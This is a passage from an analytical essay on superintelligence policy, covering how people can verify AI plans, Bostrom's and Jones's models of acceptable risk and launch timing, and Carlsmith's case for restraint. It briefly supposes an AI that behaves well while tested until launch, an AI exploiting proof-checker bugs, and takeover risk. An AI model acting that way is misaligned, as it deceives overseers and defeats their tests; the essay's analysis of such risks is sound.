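where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Ratings come entirely from past results, so someone who doesn't know how the pieces move could still make this forecast.

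The forecast assumes that the stronger player is trying to win. A spectator who didn't know that someone had bribed the grandmaster to lose would confidently predict the wrong winner. Users may know that an AI adviser is extremely capable without knowing its goals, since training can produce goals that its developers didn't intend. They can then predict that it will probably achieve its goals, but not whether they will like the result.

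The starting position matters too. According to Astral Codex Ten, a one-pawn handicap was enough to restore the human advantage in 1997, when a computer first beat the world champion. The computers' lead has since grown to about 2.4 pawns. A queen is worth at least eight pawns, so a top player who starts with an extra queen should still beat a machine that is far better at chess. An AI without money, robots or access to other computers also starts with a heavy handicap, which shrinks each time people give it more to manage.

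### Finding a plan and checking it

People who can't predict what a better planner will recommend have to trust where the plan came from, check its steps, or try it and see what happens.

Barak and Edelman are fairly hopeful about checking, because verifying an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, quantum mechanics took humanity thousands of years to discover, but universities now teach it to undergraduates. Barak and Edelman contrast two ways of using AI in a company. An AI adviser explains how each decision serves a measurable aim, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation and works only if people stick with it, so they have to trust it blindly.

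They compare the AI chief executive's strategy to a queen sacrifice in chess that is justified only by the player having a good answer to everything the opponent might do. Suppose that each side has 30 possible moves per turn and that the sacrifice pays off after five moves by each side. A brute-force search for such a plan might have to examine 30¹⁰ lines of play, or about 590 trillion, which would take 19 years on a computer that examined a million a second. Someone checking a finished plan has to consider all the opponent's moves but only one planned answer to each. That leaves 30⁵ lines, or about 24 million, which the same computer could check in 24 seconds. A person checking one line a second without sleeping would take nine months.

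Checking a plan can thus be far easier than finding one and still be too hard for anyone without a computer they trust. Chess also has rules that define every move an opponent can make, whereas there is no complete list of what a rival company or a foreign army can do.

### Seven hundred mathematics papers

People can probably check AI's work best in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. A success rate of roughly one in eleven is useful in mathematics because a failed proof does little harm if someone catches it.

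OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena, reports that about 45% of the 722 papers came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The three withdrawn papers did not include Lean code.

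A successful check in Lean shows that the statement in the code is true, but a person still has to make sure that it is the statement the paper claims to prove. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's finding that the code for about 38 of 290 results doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, though readers could easily have assumed it did.

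The checker also has to be reliable, especially if an AI might look for its weaknesses. If a checker wrongly accepted 1% of flawed proofs, an AI that tried 500 different flawed proofs would have a 99% chance of getting at least one accepted. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short burst of newly found bugs in Lean's checkers in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner, who works on Lean, hasn't seen an AI try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to, but responded by writing a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it is correct. Mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they can rely on that proof without reading its 17 million lines.

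People can rely on a proof without understanding it, and this has become a practical problem for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. For the 2026 conference, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback from an AI tool that could help them find mistakes before submitting their papers. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee raises a different concern, that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them.

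The experimental rules for 2027 limit each author to five papers and require a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and by November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665. A video gives some evidence that at least one person understands the argument, though it can't establish that the proof is correct. Someone who understands the argument is more likely to notice if the theorem answers the wrong question.

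### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures AI's ability to do long tasks with what it calls a time horizon. If a model's horizon is one hour, it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at about an hour and found that horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. The one-hour figure is now well out of date, since OpenAI's agents can finish some research tasks that take a skilled person days.

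An agent that does well on short tasks may still fail at long ones. If it finishes half of all eight-hour tasks and is equally likely to fail in any hour, it will finish only 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of forty-hour tasks. This calculation assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, but an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can keep going much longer.

This helps to explain why some of the longest tasks AI has completed are in formal mathematics. Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes how an internal Anthropic model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor first proved in the 1990s. The theorem was the last one left on a well-known list of 100 for computers to check. Lean rejects a faulty step immediately, so the model could correct each mistake before building on it.

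Long-term strategy offers no such help, which also makes it hard to train an AI to do it. Barak and Edelman point out that if each action has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward falls exponentially with the length of the plan. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, only one in about 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step plan succeeds. When they wrote, reward-based training had achieved little outside games, and it has since produced agents that write software for hours. But developers can restart a coding task as often as they like, which they couldn't do with a plan carried out in a real country.

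The tasks in these measurements also have a clear end and a fairly clear standard of success. The measurements are good evidence that AI can carry out long projects, but they provide little evidence about whether it would choose the right twenty-year project for a government.

### Advice whose results take decades

Suppose an AI recommends a new way of teaching five-year-olds and predicts that it will raise their earnings at age 40. Officials can examine the data, try the method in a few schools and see within two years whether the children read better. But they have to wait 35 years to find out whether the prediction about earnings was right, and by then the labour market may have changed so much that nobody can tell what the teaching contributed.

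| Kind of plan | What people can check before relying on it | When the main results arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Proof with Lean code | Every step, and whether the statement is the intended one | Immediately |
| Computer program | Its behaviour in tests, though hidden faults may remain | Minutes to months |
| New drug | Laboratory and animal results, then trials in patients | Years |
| Company strategy | The data and assumptions behind it | Years, with no identical company for comparison |
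| School reform | The data and assumptions, and early results from small trials | Decades |

A track record is also hard to build when results arrive so slowly. An adviser who is right 90% of the time has a 73% chance of being right three times in a row, but one who is right only 60% of the time still has a 22% chance. Three successes don't distinguish them very well. If each policy takes twenty years to judge and the government tries one at a time, it needs sixty years to collect even that much evidence. Trying several at once would provide more evidence, but only after the first twenty years.

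The remaining option is to trust the adviser because of what people know about how it works and its goals. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Some organisations may already be relying on such trust. A reader who commented on a draft of Astral Codex Ten's post suspected that AI companies were taking strategic advice from their own unreleased models, but had very little inside information.

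Governments could ask for plans that people can check along the way. An AI adviser could divide a thirty-year reform into stages, specify in advance what each should achieve, and recommend stopping if a stage falls short. This would turn one untestable prediction into several that officials can test, and let them correct the plan as they go. But it would also exclude plans that make things worse for ten years before improving them, and an adviser with unusually good foresight would have most to offer on those plans.

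## Calculating how much risk the benefits would justify

People can't try out superintelligence on a small scale first, and they may be unable to undo a launch that goes wrong, so whether to go ahead depends partly on how much risk the benefits are worth. A few researchers have tried to calculate this, and the highest risk they find justified ranges from about 1% to 97%. Their results differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how much longer people would live if all went well and about whose lives count.

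### Where the 97% comes from

The simplest model in Bostrom's 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

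If p is the catastrophe probability, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, so p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Someone who cared only about their own expected lifespan should therefore prefer launching, even with a 95% chance that everyone dies, to never launching. This result depends on success giving people 35 times the remaining life they have now. If success raised remaining life only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%.

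Bostrom considers 1,400 years a cautious figure, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. He adds that the acceptable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be higher than 97%, because such a system might not kill everyone.

### How long to wait

A choice between now and never leaves out the option of making the system safer first. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the catastrophe probability each year, but people go on dying in the meantime. The yearly death rate is m0 = 1/40 before a successful launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after it. The catastrophe probability starts at p0 and falls to p0 × e^(−rt) after t years, so a fall of 10% a year means r = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. Expected remaining life for a launch at time t is

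E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt))/m1

The first term is the life people enjoy while they wait. The second is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Another year of waiting stops raising the total when

p0 e^(−rt) = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

Solving for t gives the best delay:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

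If this is negative, the best delay is zero.

If the catastrophe probability is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 9.4 years. Around a fifth of the people alive at the start die of other causes before the launch, but the risk at launch has dropped to about 19%. Life expectancy is about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the best delay is only 3.9 years. If it falls by 1% a year, there should be no delay, because a year's research lowers the risk by half a percentage point while 2.5% of people die during that year.

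The formula gives these delays in years:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | None | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | None | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 35.5 | 15.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| *Risk at launch, if waiting is best* | *69%* | *19%* | *3.4%* | *1.0%* |

The bottom row has a single figure for each rate of progress because the starting risk, p0, doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the condition for launching. Whether another year is worth it depends on today's risk and how fast it is falling, not on how high it used to be. A higher starting risk therefore lengthens the wait without making the launch safer. Slow research makes a riskier launch acceptable, and if research made no progress, the limit would return to 97%.

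### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Many people value a benefit less the further off it is, and economists represent this with a yearly discount rate. At 3%, Bostrom's middle value, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people already have are worth about 18. This lowers the limit on acceptable risk in the choice between now and never from 97% to 44%. In the timing formula, discounting at a rate ρ changes m0 + r to m0 + ρ + r, which lengthens the wait.

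The prospect of a better life after the launch favours launching earlier, but only up to a point, because it makes it more important both to live until the launch and for the launch to succeed. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year and a 3% discount rate, people should still wait 3.6 years even if life afterwards were infinitely better. If life afterwards would be sufficiently better, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people don't want to wait for it.

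The acceptable risk also depends on how cautious people are. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, although the toss wouldn't change their life expectancy. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth less than the one before. With a typical value for this decline from health economics, doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.7 times as valuable.

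These are the best delays in years for a starting risk of 50%, calculated from the same model:

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | None | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 3% discounting | 29 | 11.3 | 3.9 |
| 3% discounting, and life after success is twice as good | None | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| The same, with moderate caution | 4.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |

These preferences change the answer by a few years at most when safety research is going reasonably well, but they can change it by decades when it is going badly. In that case, two people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree widely about when to launch.

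### A pause once the system exists

Safety research will probably progress fastest just after a superintelligent system is built. Before then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Afterwards, they can examine the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress for some weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a long slowdown after the easier problems are solved.

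For example, suppose, using invented numbers and no discounting, that the risk falls at a rate of 90% a year for the first three months after the system is ready, 50% a year for the following year, and 5% a year after that. If the risk was 5% when the system became ready, people should launch after three months. If it was above about 12%, they should launch after fifteen months, when the fast progress ends. Most of Bostrom's scenarios give similar pauses, of months or a few years.

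The risk can still be high when a short pause ends. If the risk of killing everyone starts at 99% in this example, it is still 28% after fifteen months, but people should launch anyway because further waiting achieves so little.

Bostrom sums up the resulting strategy, fast development followed by a pause once the system exists, as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it is best to accelerate development so that the burst of progress comes sooner. That advice is risky if the burst never comes, and nobody has yet had such a system to study. The strategy also works only if developers are able to pause, and Bostrom notes that the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead.

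### Launching when the evidence is good enough

In the models so far, people know how dangerous the system is. Bostrom also presents a model in which they don't know, but can run tests. When the system becomes ready, the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk at that moment.

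Before the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50% to 40%. Safer systems are more likely to pass, so by Bayes' rule a pass lowers the estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. Someone who can respond to the results, instead of having to pick a launch date in advance, can launch earlier after several passes and keep working after several failures. The best plan is therefore a policy that sets out what evidence would justify launching and what would justify more work.

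In Bostrom's calculations, testing always improves the expected outcome, sometimes by bringing the launch forward and sometimes by making it safer. The gains are small because the tests are crude and infrequent, and can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Real tests might also guide the research. But their value depends on whether decision-makers will act on a bad result, and whether dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. An AI that knew it was being tested might behave well until it was launched. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, a pass would leave the estimate at 40%.

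### When the prize is wealth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), an economics paper, compares gains in living standards with the risk of extinction. In its basic model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. An extra year of use is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what a person consumes in a year, since 10% ÷ 1% = 10. In the United States the ratio is now about six, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, and they should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches ten.

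How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, people should keep going for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, with a total extinction risk of one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% risk each year, they shouldn't use it at all, because 10% ÷ 2% is only 5.

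Jones also considers a single risk that people take once, when they adopt the AI. These are the highest probabilities of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For people with ordinary attitudes to wealth (a γ of 2 or 3), even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because those who are already comfortable have little left to gain from it. A longer life justifies much more, so for them the case for accepting a large risk depends on medicine. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, with future years discounted at 1%, would by itself justify a risk of 1 − (0.01 + 0.005)/(0.01 + 0.01) = 25%. This is essentially Bostrom's calculation with a smaller extension of life.

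Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that the model's results were neither predictions nor recommendations. The model leaves out the possibility of waiting until the AI is safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended it to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error in the search for the best pause. With the corrected code, pausing was best in some cases.

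### How much to spend on lowering the risk

People can also pay to reduce the risk instead of just accepting or refusing it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US government agencies value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person, which is about $85,000. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of a year's output by limiting economic activity during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

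In the main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Jones concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of its output each year. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third. These calculations don't include the value of future generations.

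These percentages look too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 a person if a life is valued at $10 million. The model appears to include only one year of the programme's cost but the benefit of all ten.

A simpler calculation still supports substantial spending if the risk is large. Spending 1% of output for ten years costs about $8,500 a person, so it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.085 percentage points. That means removing about a twelfth of a 1% risk, which may or may not be possible, but less than a hundredth of a 10% risk. Companies have little reason to spend that much, because most of the people they would protect aren't their customers or shareholders.

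### Counting future generations

Binder's minimal timing model takes the impersonal view and considers only whether humanity survives. If δ is the yearly chance that some other catastrophe ends civilisation, humanity's chance of surviving until a launch at time t and then through it is

e^(−δt) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt))

In Binder's formula, civilisation's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is highest if AI is launched when its risk has fallen to δ/(δ + r), where δ is the yearly danger to civilisation from other causes and r is the rate at which the risk from AI falls. Bostrom's formula is nearly the same, but it replaces δ with an individual's yearly risk of dying, 2.5%. If the yearly danger to civilisation is 0.1%, and the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Binder's formula gives a best delay of 38 years and a risk at launch of 0.9%, compared with 9.4 years and 19%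 under Bostrom's.

Binder concluded from this that publishing a new safety technique could lead a developer to go ahead with a launch it would otherwise have postponed. If the technique cut the risk from 30% to 15%, the remaining risk would still be far too high for humanity as a whole, but low enough to satisfy a developer who cares only about people alive today.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives the classic argument for patience on the impersonal view. If humanity eventually settles other galaxies, vast numbers of people could live there, so every year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. A catastrophe would lose far more, because those galaxies will last for billions of years and it would lose all of that time, whereas a delay loses only the beginning. If a good future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth as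 much as ten million years of it, so a small cut in risk can justify even a very long delay.

Nobody could wait that long, because other dangers would probably end civilisation first. On the impersonal view, those dangers are the main drawback of delay, and the years lost from the far future hardly matter.

Jones reaches a different result. Caring more about the future makes people less willing to gamble for wealth, but if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%. In Jones's simplest illustration, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so the population is permanently twice as large, which would justify a 50% chance of extinction. But this assumes that people must take the risk now or lose the longer lives permanently. If a safer launch fifty years later could bring the same benefit, people who cared about the distant future would wait.

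Most people's concerns probably lie somewhere between the two views, and even a modest concern for future people would make a large difference. Suppose people alive today would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of future people. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

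### Whose interests, and whose consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today, and mostly counts their well-being rather than what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after they die, and a calculation based on their own lifespans leaves that out. He expects that most people, asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1% and find the question absurd.

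Bostrom's paper considers people's concern for one another. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but grandchildren may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents, so he thinks the effects roughly cancel out. Häggström points out that this still covers only people who already exist.

Häggström also suspects that the paper lets Bostrom leave readers with a case for haste and then, if anyone objects, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. In online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view as his overall position. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to study one part at a time. He also pointed out that his earlier papers had done the same for the impersonal view, and that governments usually act on something narrower than either, since they care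 much more about their own citizens than about foreigners.

One can reasonably work out what a view implies without endorsing it. But the fact that governments neglect future people doesn't show that they should, and caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. The paper also presents its comparison with surgery as correct without saying that it depends on the person-affecting view.

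The objection about consent is harder to answer. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone launches superintelligence, but that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper, though he does say that his models are not policy recommendations, that nobody fully controls the timing, and that a badly run pause could backfire.

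Consent matters because the best launch date differs between people. Under Bostrom's formula, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live should wait about four months and accept a 48% risk, while someone with 70 years left should wait 14 years, until the risk is 11%. Bostrom suggests that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and can't wait as long.

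That conclusion would change if people had little to gain from living much beyond seventy. The old would then have had most of what life can offer, and an early launch would mainly endanger the young. Bostrom rejects this idea because people's reluctance to live longer probably comes from the poor health and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study in which most hospital patients aged 80 or over valued their time highly even while they were ill. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

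### Who would get the extra centuries

Bostrom's formula assumes that everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life. If only a tenth of survivors receive the treatment and the rest still have 40 years, average remaining life after a successful launch is 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 77%. If one in a hundred receives it, the limit falls to 25%. These limits are based on averages, which obscure a conflict of interest, because anyone who expected to be left out would lose from a launch at any risk above zero.

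The same averaging causes problems when it is applied to deaths. Bostrom says the probability of catastrophe can also be read as the expected share of people the launch would kill. The 97% limit would then allow a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would consider monstrous. Jones acknowledges a related weakness in the economic model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population because each person's own risk is the same. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk of it.

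None of these models allows for an outcome worse than death. If a permanent dictatorship used superintelligence to control people for 1,400 years, the formula would count those years as a benefit.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for hurry also assumes that people will keep dying at today's rate until the launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years, with a 19% risk at launch. If other medical advances raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 200 years, the best delay would grow to about 24 years and the risk at launch would drop to 4%. Bostrom notes that the treatments needn't exist yet. If people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry a lower risk of dying than waiting ten years does now.

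Critics complain that Bostrom treats such a breakthrough as a variation on the model and never estimates how likely it is. A fair calculation would compare an early launch with a serious effort to slow ageing by other means. Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly. If death rates change suddenly around the time superintelligence becomes possible, he expects them to rise, for instance because of new biological weapons. Such a rise would favour a shorter wait.

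Some critics also asked why the paper ignores cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If it worked, people who died before a safe launch could still benefit from advanced AI. Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics, or better still in anti-ageing medicine, would be a good reason to launch later. He thinks current freezing methods may already be good enough, but hardly anyone uses them.

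### Numbers nobody knows

All these calculations depend on the probability of catastrophe, which informed people estimate very differently. Christiano's recent estimates imply about a 30% chance of a takeover if superintelligence arrives within a year, while MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene. If the risk fell by 10% a year, the best delay under Bostrom's formula would be about four and a half years for an initial risk of 30% and fifteen years for one of 90%.

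The rate of safety progress may matter even more, because the acceptable risk at launch is 3.4% if the risk halves each year but 69% if it falls by 1% a year. Nobody has measured this rate, and it may not be positive, since developers could spend the waiting time making the system more capable, which may make it harder to control.

Uncertainty about how fast the risk will fall is a reason to wait a little. Suppose the risk is 50% today and people don't know whether it will fall by 1% or 50% a year. Launching at once gives a life expectancy of 700 years in either case. If they wait a year and learn that progress is slow, they can launch then, having lost about ten years of life expectancy. If they learn that it is fast, they can wait about three more years and raise their life expectancy to about 1,230 years.

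## Slowing down or stopping short of superintelligence

Knowing the best launch date is useful only if someone can delay the launch until then. In the tenth essay of his series, Carlsmith argues that people who reject capability restraint outright, but admit that humanity might need it to survive, are in effect planning to die if it does. He wants companies and governments to "build the brakes" now, so that they can slow down if the evidence of danger grows.

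### Who can slow AI down, and for how long

The easiest kind of restraint to arrange is for the leading company to use its lead for safety work. A company six months ahead can use that time to test and correct its system and still launch first. It needs no law or treaty to do this. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it creates no new authority that could abuse its power and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the lead is now only a few months, and leads will stay short if every company races to build one for later use. A company can also leave the race and publish safety research instead. That may help the remaining companies, but they will continue to create the danger that made it leave.

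Domestic rules can last much longer. In the version Carlsmith favours, a company that wants to build a more capable system must first give a regulator a safety case, a detailed argument that the system will be safe, and cannot legally proceed until a neutral body agrees. The regulator doesn't need any AI of its own, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft without making them. Companies can still compete and keep their methods secret from one another. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a determined government could enforce this within its borders, since governments already ban some kinds of weapons research. Bostrom points out that it may be hard to write sensible safety criteria precisely enough, and that an exemption for national security could push the work into the military. The rules also don't bind developers in other countries.

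An international agreement could cover those developers, and with tight enforcement it could last for decades. Carlsmith thinks a few years is more realistic, because countries can hide research on better algorithms. Inspectors can look for data centres and trace advanced chips, which only a handful of companies can make, but a small team looking for more efficient training methods is much harder to find. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty that banned it but had no effective inspections.

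Governments would also have to agree on when development could continue. An international body can judge whether an American system is safe only if it knows a good deal about how the system works. If some of the body's staff secretly work for China, those details could help a hidden Chinese project, which would then need fewer chips to catch up. A national regulator can avoid this problem because it isn't competing to build AI. A milder version of the problem has already come up inside the United States, where Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment because it might have helped other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. An international body could also publish its verdict and keep the evidence secret, but rival governments would have to trust a verdict they couldn't check.

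Some proposals rely more on force than on trust. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2025 that countries might hold back because they expect rivals to sabotage any project that looks too dangerous. Carlsmith considers this unstable, since it stops working once a country learns to protect its data centres. A treaty could address this by requiring countries to build data centres where the other side could destroy them if the agreement broke down. That would make cheating less attractive, but it would also give each side an easy target in any other conflict.

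### A race in which both sides may prefer to wait

People often describe the race to superintelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither rushed. Carlsmith thinks this may be too pessimistic. In his example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if your rival does, and a 10% chance if both go slowly.

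Whether you should rush depends on how much you would mind your rival winning. Suppose that a world led by your country is worth 1 to you, a world led by your rival is worth v, extinction is worth 0, and a shared outcome is worth (1 + v)/2. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives what you can expect:

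| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.45 + 0.45v | 0.4v |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.2v |

If your rival holds back, holding back is better for you too when 0.45 + 0.45v is more than 0.5, or when v is above 0.11. This means holding back is better even if you think a world led by your rival would be only an eighth as good as one led by you. If your rival rushes, rushing is better for you, because 0.25 + 0.2v is greater than 0.4v for any v up to 1.

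Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does, and to chase hares if the other doesn't. It is therefore stable for both to hunt the stag or for both to chase hares, and the hunters' expectations of each other decide which happens. If v falls below 0.11, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which you do better by rushing even if your rival holds back. If the same is true for your rival, you both rush and end up worse off than if you had both held back. With v at 0, each side can expect 0.25 if both rush, but would get 0.45 if both held back.

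In a stag hunt, you must also decide how much to trust the other side. If v is 0.8, holding back is the better choice as long as you think there is at least a 23% chance that your rival will hold back too. That threshold rises to 46% if v is 0.5 and 84% if v is 0.2. Inspections are therefore most valuable between countries that dislike each other. Announcing that the other side is bound to cheat can do harm, because it gives both sides a reason to rush.

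The example assumes that only the first system matters. If both countries built a system and each could separately cause extinction, the chance of surviving both would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If you had an even chance of leading the world after surviving, rushing against a rival who also rushed would be worth only 0.1 + 0.1v. Holding back would then be better whatever your rival did, provided v was above one-third.

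Mistaken beliefs about the risk can make the situation much worse. If you think rushing alone carries a 20% risk instead of 50%, you should hold back only if v is above 0.78. If you think rushing is no more dangerous than going slowly, you should rush unless you are equally happy for your rival to win. Carlsmith warns that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may not even want a treaty that binds both sides. Evidence about the risk is more likely to change such a government's mind than a rival's promise to behave.

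### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, a pause could come too early, achieve nothing, and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Carlsmith responds by proposing a safety standard for each new level of AI, rather than a single pause. Each standard would come with a realistic way to meet it, and development would slow only when a system fell short. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks today's models are so informative that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

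AI development could also move underground, or to less careful countries. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could prevent this for at least a few years by controlling chips, and that those would be the most valuable years for safety research. Controlling algorithms as well would allow a longer pause, but it would require surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

Bostrom also lists the danger that the measures used to enforce a pause, such as that surveillance, push the world towards totalitarianism. Concentrated power is Carlsmith's main worry about restraint, and he offers no complete answer to it. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, giving their powers an expiry date and requiring them to work openly. He also notes that unrestrained AI development can concentrate power. Restraint could also cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states, a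 risk that Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have often been too quick to dismiss.

When a pause ends, AI might advance in one dangerous jump. Suppose training runs stay the same size for three years, while each year training methods become three times as efficient and the stock of chips doubles. The first company to train a model afterwards could use 3³ × 2³ = 216 times as much effective computing power as before. Society would have had no experience with the systems in between. Approving new systems in stages would spread out the jump, but only if the agreement lasted through those stages.

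A pause also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. Carlsmith puts an individual's risk of dying at 0.75% a year, based on about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people, and the risk to civilisation at 0.1% a year. Even if superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects safety research to achieve that reduction each year for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

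Bostrom's figure for individuals is 2.5% a year, which Carlsmith considers much too high. For a short delay, Carlsmith's figure is better because it is close to the share of people who die each year. Over several decades it becomes too low, because the people alive today grow old. Using Carlsmith's figure in Bostrom's formula raises the best delay from 9.4 years to about 20, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

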